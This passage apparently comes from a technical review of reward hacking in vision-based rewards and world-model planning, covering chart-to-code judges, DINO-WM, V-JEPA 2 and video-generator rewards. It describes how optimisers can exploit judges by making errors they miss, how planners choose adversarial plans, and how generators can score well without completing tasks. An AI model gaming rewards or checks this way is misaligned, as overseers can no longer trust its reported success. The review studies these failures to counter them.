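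The paper doesn't describe what the robots trained on Gemini's grades did when they failed. They may have learned to hold the monkey above the towel, or the grades may have been too noisy for them to learn anything. Luo, Xu and colleagues recorded which drawer the robot opened, so their drawer experiments are more informative on this point.

### A visual judge for charts and tables

A language model that turns pictures of charts into code can change any part of its output, so an optimiser has more freedom than it does with a robot. A program runs the code, renders the result and compares it with the original chart. In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that DINO gave a similarity above 0.99 to a chart with errors in its colour scale, vertical axis and data point positions. DINO tends to overlook small shifts, which can change the data a chart shows.

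They trained a judge to list the differences between two images, with the location and severity of each. The training set contained 340,000 image pairs, with errors that models had either inserted deliberately or made naturally, and GPT-5 mini labelled the differences. If $S$ is the total severity of the errors the judge lists and $S_{\max}$ the highest total in the current batch, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{render}} + 1 - \frac{S}{S_{\max}},$$

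where $r_{\text{render}}$ is 1 if the code runs and 0 otherwise. An error that the judge misses costs nothing. The learner can therefore raise its reward either by correcting errors or by making errors that the judge doesn't list.

During training on charts, the DINO reward rose quickly and then levelled off, while the reward from the Visual-ERM judge kept rising. Liu and colleagues interpret the plateau as reward hacking. Separate benchmarks give better evidence than these curves, each of which shows only the reward that the model was training on. The DINO reward may have levelled off because similarity was already near its maximum, and the judge's score could have kept rising because the model was exploiting the judge.

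| Training reward | Charts | Tables | Vector graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 69.6 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 | 86.3 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 |

Training with the DINO reward produced most of the improvement on charts that Visual-ERM did, but it made the model much worse on tables, where the exact text and numbers matter most. It also made the model slightly worse on vector graphics, though that experiment started from a different model than the one used for charts and tables.

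The gains on all three benchmarks suggest that the judge wasn't badly exploited within these training runs. The chart result is slightly less independent evidence, because a GPT model grades half of that score and may miss some of the same errors as a judge trained on GPT-5 mini's labels. However, the other half of the score also improved.

None of the main experiments searched for wrong charts that the judge would rate highly. Liu and colleagues tested the judge on 1,335 fixed image pairs, where it achieved an F1 score of 42.1 out of 100. F1 combines the share of listed errors that are real with the share of real errors that the judge lists. The judge did slightly better than the strongest general model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 40.6, but its mistakes still leave many errors for a learner to exploit. The training objective also penalised the model being trained for moving away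 from its starting point, which limited how far it could search.

The judge was almost as useful for guiding revisions as for training. In another experiment, the original model drew a chart, then revised its code up to three times using the judge's list of errors. Its score rose from 69.6 to 77.6, compared with 78.0 after reinforcement learning. When the model reviewed its own work instead, its score fell to 65.7. Three revisions give a model far less opportunity to exploit the judge's weaknesses than a full training run does, although a fourth round slightly lowered the score of the model that had already trained with the judge.

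## Do these remedies still work when planning happens inside a world model?

A planner with a world model can search for a false goal state without moving the robot, whereas a learner that trains on camera images has to reach one before it can earn reward there. The world model consists of an encoder and a predictor, a network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. The planner looks for actions that lead to the goal's embedding, so it can still exploit the encoder's false goal states. It can also exploit the predictor's mistakes, which several of the remedies don't address.

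### Planning by embedding distance

Let $E$ be the encoder, $P$ the predictor, $o_0$ the current image and $o_g$ the goal image. The program sets $\hat z_0 = E(o_0)$ and predicts the effect of a sequence of actions one step at a time:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = P(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad C(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = \|\hat z_T - E(o_g)\|^2.$$

The planner usually searches for the sequence with the lowest cost $C$ using the cross-entropy method. This method draws many random sequences, keeps those with the lowest costs, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to them. After several rounds, it returns the mean of the final distribution. With ten rounds of 500 sequences, the planner compares 5,000 imagined futures before the arm moves.

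Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *DINO-WM*, an early system of this kind, on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. They trained only the predictor, using recorded attempts without rewards or expert demonstrations. The encoder outputs one vector for each patch of the image, and the planning objective compares all of these vectors with those of the goal image. The next table gives success rates over 50 start and goal pairs for four simulated tasks, using either DINOv2 patches or one of three encoders that output a single vector per image.

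| Encoder | Maze | Door in a wall | Arm reaching | Pushing an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINO, one vector | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M, one vector | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, one vector | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute this result to the loss of spatial detail in a single vector. That loss can make the planner's comparison of outcomes with the goal less precise, and it can also give the predictor less information. The table doesn't show which effect matters more.

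In another test, the planner pushed objects whose shapes were missing from the training data and succeeded only 34% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the difficulty of inferring the objects' physical properties, which would make it mainly a prediction problem. They also say their method needs recordings that cover states and actions well.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) moved from simulation to real robot arms. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video that included failed attempts. The planner searches for actions that minimise the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and goal embeddings, executes only the first, then takes a new image and plans again.

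In three reaching tests with one camera, the gripper ended within 4 cm of its target. This is encouraging because depth is hard to judge from one view, but a 4 cm error is large for placing a mug on a shelf. The program also limited each action to about 13 cm because larger movements were rare in the predictor's training data, so the result depends partly on a restricted search.

For pick-and-place tasks, a person supplied two intermediate goal images as well as the final one. The planner aimed at the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4. It switched goals on this schedule without checking whether the gripper was holding the object.

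### Encoder errors and prediction errors

A plan can fail even though its predicted cost is low. To find out why, *PhyLatent* (2026) compares two costs for the same plan $A$:

$$J_{\text{pred}}(A) = \|\hat z(A) - z_g\|^2, \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(A) = \|z(o^A) - z_g\|^2.$$

The first cost uses the predicted embedding. For the second, the program executes the plan and encodes an image $o^A$ of the result. The table uses invented numbers for the mug task to show how the two costs separate the errors.

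| What the plan really does | $J_{\text{pred}}$ | $J_{\text{obs}}$ | Task done? | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands the mug on the upper shelf | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes | None |
| Holds the mug in front of the shelf | 0.02 | 0.03 | No | Encoder or camera |
| Drops the mug on the floor | 0.01 | 0.90 | No | Predictor |
| Stands the mug on the shelf by another route | 0.70 | 0.05 | Yes | Predictor |

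The planner picks the plan that drops the mug because that plan has the lowest predicted cost. If someone corrects the predictor, the planner instead picks the plan that holds the mug in front of the shelf, which exploits an error in the encoder. The last row shows a less visible error, in which the predictor makes a good plan's cost too high and the planner never tries it.

*PhyLatent* applied this comparison to three failures in a simulated cube task, restoring the simulator to the moment of each decision and executing alternative plans from there. On a real robot, one can usually measure $J_{\text{obs}}$ only for the plan the robot carried out, so good plans that the predictor underrated go undetected. Three cases are also too few to show how common each error is.

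A low average prediction error doesn't rule out such failures. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that training measures errors on recorded attempts, while planning depends on how alternative actions from the same starting point are ranked, so it checks the planner's choice against physical measurements, such as the position of a block. In one test, each starting point has four candidate plans. Regret is the physical error of the plan with the lowest embedding cost, minus the smallest physical error among the four.

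Suppose the four plans would leave the mug 6, 2, 8 and 11 cm from its target, and the first has the lowest embedding cost. Choosing it gives a regret of 4 cm, the difference between 6 and 2. This measure detects a bad ranking whether the encoder or the predictor caused it, but a regret of zero can also mean that all four plans were equally bad. Four fixed candidates put little optimisation pressure on the model, and the paper distinguishes this test from success with the full cross-entropy search.

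*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studies the full search and calls a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. To measure how often the search itself causes the failure, the paper considers only problems where at least one round of the search produced a plan that would work. The adversarial rate is the share of these problems in which the final plan fails. A rate of 20% would mean that in one in five of them, the planner found a working plan and then replaced it with one that looked better but failed.

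The paper reports that scores computed from the model's prediction don't separate adversarial plans from genuine ones. Even measures of how unfamiliar the predicted states look don't separate them, because the planner has already selected for plans with convincing predictions. The paper proposes a "round-trip check", which tests a plan against its own prediction and doesn't require retraining the world model. This check should help with prediction errors, but it can't be expected to reject the held mug, where the prediction is accurate and the error comes from the encoder.

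### Which remedies affect which error

The table lists what each remedy can do about the two errors when the planner searches over predicted embeddings.

| Remedy | False goal states of the encoder | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start-to-goal projection | Removes some and admits others | Can hide them |
| Several encoders | Removes those that the encoders don't share | Not designed to correct them |
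| Second camera | Removes those visible only from the new angle | Adds a second view to predict |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Removes those its training covers | May require a new predictor |
| Several predictors, with a disagreement penalty | No effect | Reduces those that the predictors don't share |
| Vision-language model on a decoded prediction | Removes a few | Almost no effect |
| Vision-language model on the real outcome | Detects those that the camera shows | Detects them after the action |

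Projection can hide a prediction error because it discounts deviation from the line between the start and goal embeddings. Suppose these embeddings are 1 apart. Plan A's predicted embedding is 90% of the way along the line and 0.1 away from it. Plan B's is 95% of the way along but 0.8 away, in a region where no real image of the kitchen is embedded. Without projection, the squared distance to the goal is 0.02 for A and about 0.64 for B. With full projection, it is 0.01 for A and 0.0025 for B, so the planner chooses B even though its predicted embedding is impossible. In this example, the planner chooses B at any projection strength above about 0.89.

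Each encoder in an ensemble needs its own predictor, since a predictor trained on DINO embeddings can't output CLIP embeddings. The predictors may make different mistakes, which would help a little. But predictors trained on the same recordings will all lack examples of whatever those recordings omit, such as a mug slipping from the gripper.

Using several predictors that share one encoder has the same problem. A planner can add a penalty when their outputs differ, which discourages plans that rely on unreliable predictions. But if the encoder gives the held mug and the standing mug the same embedding, accurate predictors will all output that embedding. The penalty is then zero, and the false goal state still scores well.

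Fine-tuning the encoder changes its embeddings, so a predictor trained on the old ones may no longer fit. A head on top of a frozen encoder avoids this, because the program can apply it to both the predicted embedding and the goal's. But the head also magnifies prediction errors. In the earlier example, the two shelves differed only in one coordinate, 0.05 against −0.05, and a head multiplied it by 20. A predictor that confuses the shelves makes a squared error of only 0.01 in the original embedding, about 1% of the embedding's squared length. Training therefore penalizes this mistake only weakly, even though the repaired cost depends on that coordinate.

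### Planning without sentences

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so a planner that uses it can't take "a mug" as a baseline, add a negative prompt or average over paraphrases. The baseline has to be an image, and the obvious choice is the first image of the attempt. With that baseline, any visible change can again look like progress.

If the program takes the latest image as the baseline each time it replans, the direction from baseline to goal changes as the robot works. Once the mug is almost in place, the remaining difference between the latest image and the goal image may come mostly from shadows. The projection would then give most weight to the shadows. Keeping the first image as the baseline avoids this.

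A goal image also can't specify a requirement such as "release the mug" separately from the rest of the scene. Using more goal images, as Assran and colleagues did for picking and placing, doesn't change that. They also connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model that answers questions about videos. In principle, such a model might answer questions about predicted embeddings too, but the robot experiments planned only with goal images.

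### Checking before and after acting

A vision-language model needs an image, so to check a plan before the robot moves, the program has to use a decoder to turn the predicted embedding back into one. Zhou and colleagues trained such a decoder separately from the predictor, to inspect predictions, and planning works without it. Its images closely matched the real outcomes of given action sequences. That is a weaker test than decoding the predicted outcomes of plans that a search has selected for their low predicted cost.

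The decoder's only input is the predicted embedding, so checking the decoded image can't catch every error. If the predictor wrongly outputs the goal's embedding for a plan that drops the mug, the decoded image shows the goal, and even a perfect judge passes the plan. If the encoder gives the held mug and the standing mug the same embedding, both decode to the same image. Checking the decoded image helps when the embedding contains the relevant detail but the distance gives it too little weight, as with the two shelves.

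An image of the real outcome contains information that the world model's prediction lacks. Comparing its embedding with the predicted one reveals prediction errors, and a vision-language model can check the image for details the encoder missed, though it can't see a gripper hidden behind the mug. But the image is available only after the robot acts, when the mug may already have fallen to the floor.

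Replanning after every action reduces this risk for prediction errors, because the robot starts each new plan from what really happened. It may still repeat a mistake if the predictor keeps making the same error. Replanning doesn't help with encoder errors. Once the robot holds the mug in front of the shelf, the real image's embedding is also close to the goal's, so the planner finds no better action and the robot stays there.

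If the robot can undo a movement, it is therefore reasonable to act first and check the result afterwards. Before an action it can't undo, such as releasing a mug over the edge of a shelf, an earlier check is worthwhile, but it needs information from outside the prediction, such as a measurement of the mug's current position.

### EgoForge's composite reward

Some world models predict video frames instead of embeddings, so a vision-language model can judge their output without a separate decoder. Two recent studies train such models using visual rewards. Here, training the world model optimises the reward, and a false goal state is a generated video that scores well without showing the task being done.

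*EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates first-person videos of everyday tasks from a starting image, an instruction and, optionally, a picture from another viewpoint. After ordinary training, the researchers used the generator to make six videos for each of 2,000 tasks and scored them all. They then trained it towards the videos that scored above their task's average and away from the others.

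The reward has four parts worth up to 2 points each. GPT-5.5 judges three of them:

- Goal completion covers whether the required changes happen and whether the last frame matches a target image.
- Scene consistency covers whether the surroundings stay the same and whether details from the target image leak into them.
- Temporal causality covers whether the motion is physically plausible and whether each change has a visible cause.

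The fourth part, perceptual fidelity, comes from standard measures of video quality.

To test for a shortcut, the researchers made a static clip that repeats the target image in every frame. It scored 0.82 for matching the target, but only 0.30 for environment consistency and 0.21 for temporal causality. Its overall reward was 0.44, below the median of 0.68 for generated videos. A reward based only on the last frame would have rated the clip highly, so adding the consistency and causality scores does prevent this particular shortcut.

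However, the researchers designed this shortcut by hand and didn't search for others. A more dangerous shortcut might be a realistic video in which someone moves plausibly through an unchanged kitchen and never does the task. If the overall reward is the sum of the four parts divided by 8, such a video could score up to 0.75, which is above the median, with no points for goal completion.

Training improved measures outside the reward. When the auxiliary picture came from the start of the clip, and so didn't reveal the outcome, DINO similarity to the real videos rose from 58.07 to 60.40 and motion errors fell by 27%. Twenty people rated videos from the main version, and their average score for how well the videos followed the instruction rose from 3.94 to 4.75 out of 5. These results make it unlikely that the generator mostly learned to exploit the judge.

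The optimisation pressure may have been light. According to the implementation details, the judge scored 12,000 videos from the frozen starting model, which would mean it never scored the improved generator's videos during training. A figure caption, however, describes refreshing the older model between iterations. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Qwen3-VL as the judge gave a similar final DINO similarity (60.8 compared with 61.25). But the two judges rank videos similarly, with a correlation of 0.78, so they could share errors.

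### Gates in Reward as an Agent

In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) address the problem of rewards that let high visual quality make up for a failed task. They first trained robot-video models against two general video rewards and found high-scoring clips with recurring faults. Some clips hid physical defects behind blur or obstructions, while others showed little motion, simplified the background or violated physical laws. One clip in which an obstruction hid defects scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.

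Their replacement is a vision-language model that first describes 32 frames without seeing the instruction, so the instruction can't influence the description. Separately, it turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements. It then compares the description with the requirements, looks again at disputed frames, and uses one program to track moving points and another to measure how far the motion departs from V-JEPA 2's predictions. A final review checks for missing or invented requirements.

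The model grades task completion $T$, physical plausibility $P$ and visual quality $V$, and a fixed formula combines the grades:

$$R = (0.70\,T + 0.20\,P + 0.10\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P).$$

The program overrides the result and sets the reward to 0 if the evidence shows that the task failed, or if essential parts of the video are too unclear to justify credit. If one of the tools fails, the program repeats the evaluation or leaves the video out of training.

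Without the gates, training can reward a failed task slightly more than a partial success. A clear, physically plausible video of a failed task has $T=0$, $P=1$ and $V=1$, which gives 0.30. A clear video with partial success but major physical defects has $T=0.45$, $P=0.25$ and $V=1$, which gives 0.29. The gate reduces the failure's score to 0 and leaves the partial success at 0.29.

Li and colleagues tested the reward on 80 difficult clips. Sixty showed a failure or were too unclear to judge, and the other 20 showed real progress. They ran the reward with two vision-language models, Doubao 2.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

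| Reward | Failed or unclear clips with a positive reward (of 60) | Clips with progress that got zero (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 60 | 0 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 60 | 0 |
| Agent without the failure gate, Doubao | 48 | 3 |
| Full agent, Doubao | 0 | 0 |
| Agent without the failure gate, Qwen | 51 | 1 |
| Full agent, Qwen | 3 | 1 |

The gate accounts for most of the improvement, and it didn't reject more of the clips that show progress. But the count treats any positive reward for a failure as an error, which favours a method that sets those rewards to exactly zero. Training here compares videos of the same task, so a small positive reward for a failure does harm mainly when it exceeds the reward for real progress. The table doesn't show how often that happened.

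The clips are also not an independent test, because Li and colleagues used them while revising the reward through 16 versions. The labels came from automatic judgements rather than human ones. Li and colleagues also did not search for new videos that could pass the finished gates.

They then trained three video world models with this reward and a new method for generating more varied motion. Accuracy on questions about the videos in a robotics benchmark rose by 0.80, 3.08 and 2.88 percentage points. These gains combine the effects of the reward and the new method. With the same reward and an earlier method, one model scored 84.03, compared with 83.87 before training, although the two figures may come from different video resolutions. No matching run used a different reward or omitted the gates, so we can't tell from the benchmark results whether the gates prevented exploitation during training.

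Neither study had a robot act on the trained model's predictions, which leaves a risk specific to world models untested. Both rewards favour videos in which the task succeeds. That suits a generator meant to illustrate an instruction, but a planner needs a model that predicts failure when the actions would fail. Training a model to show success could make it predict success too often, and the planner would then find more plans that work only in the prediction. Testing this would require executing plans made with the model before and after training and comparing how often the predicted successes happen.
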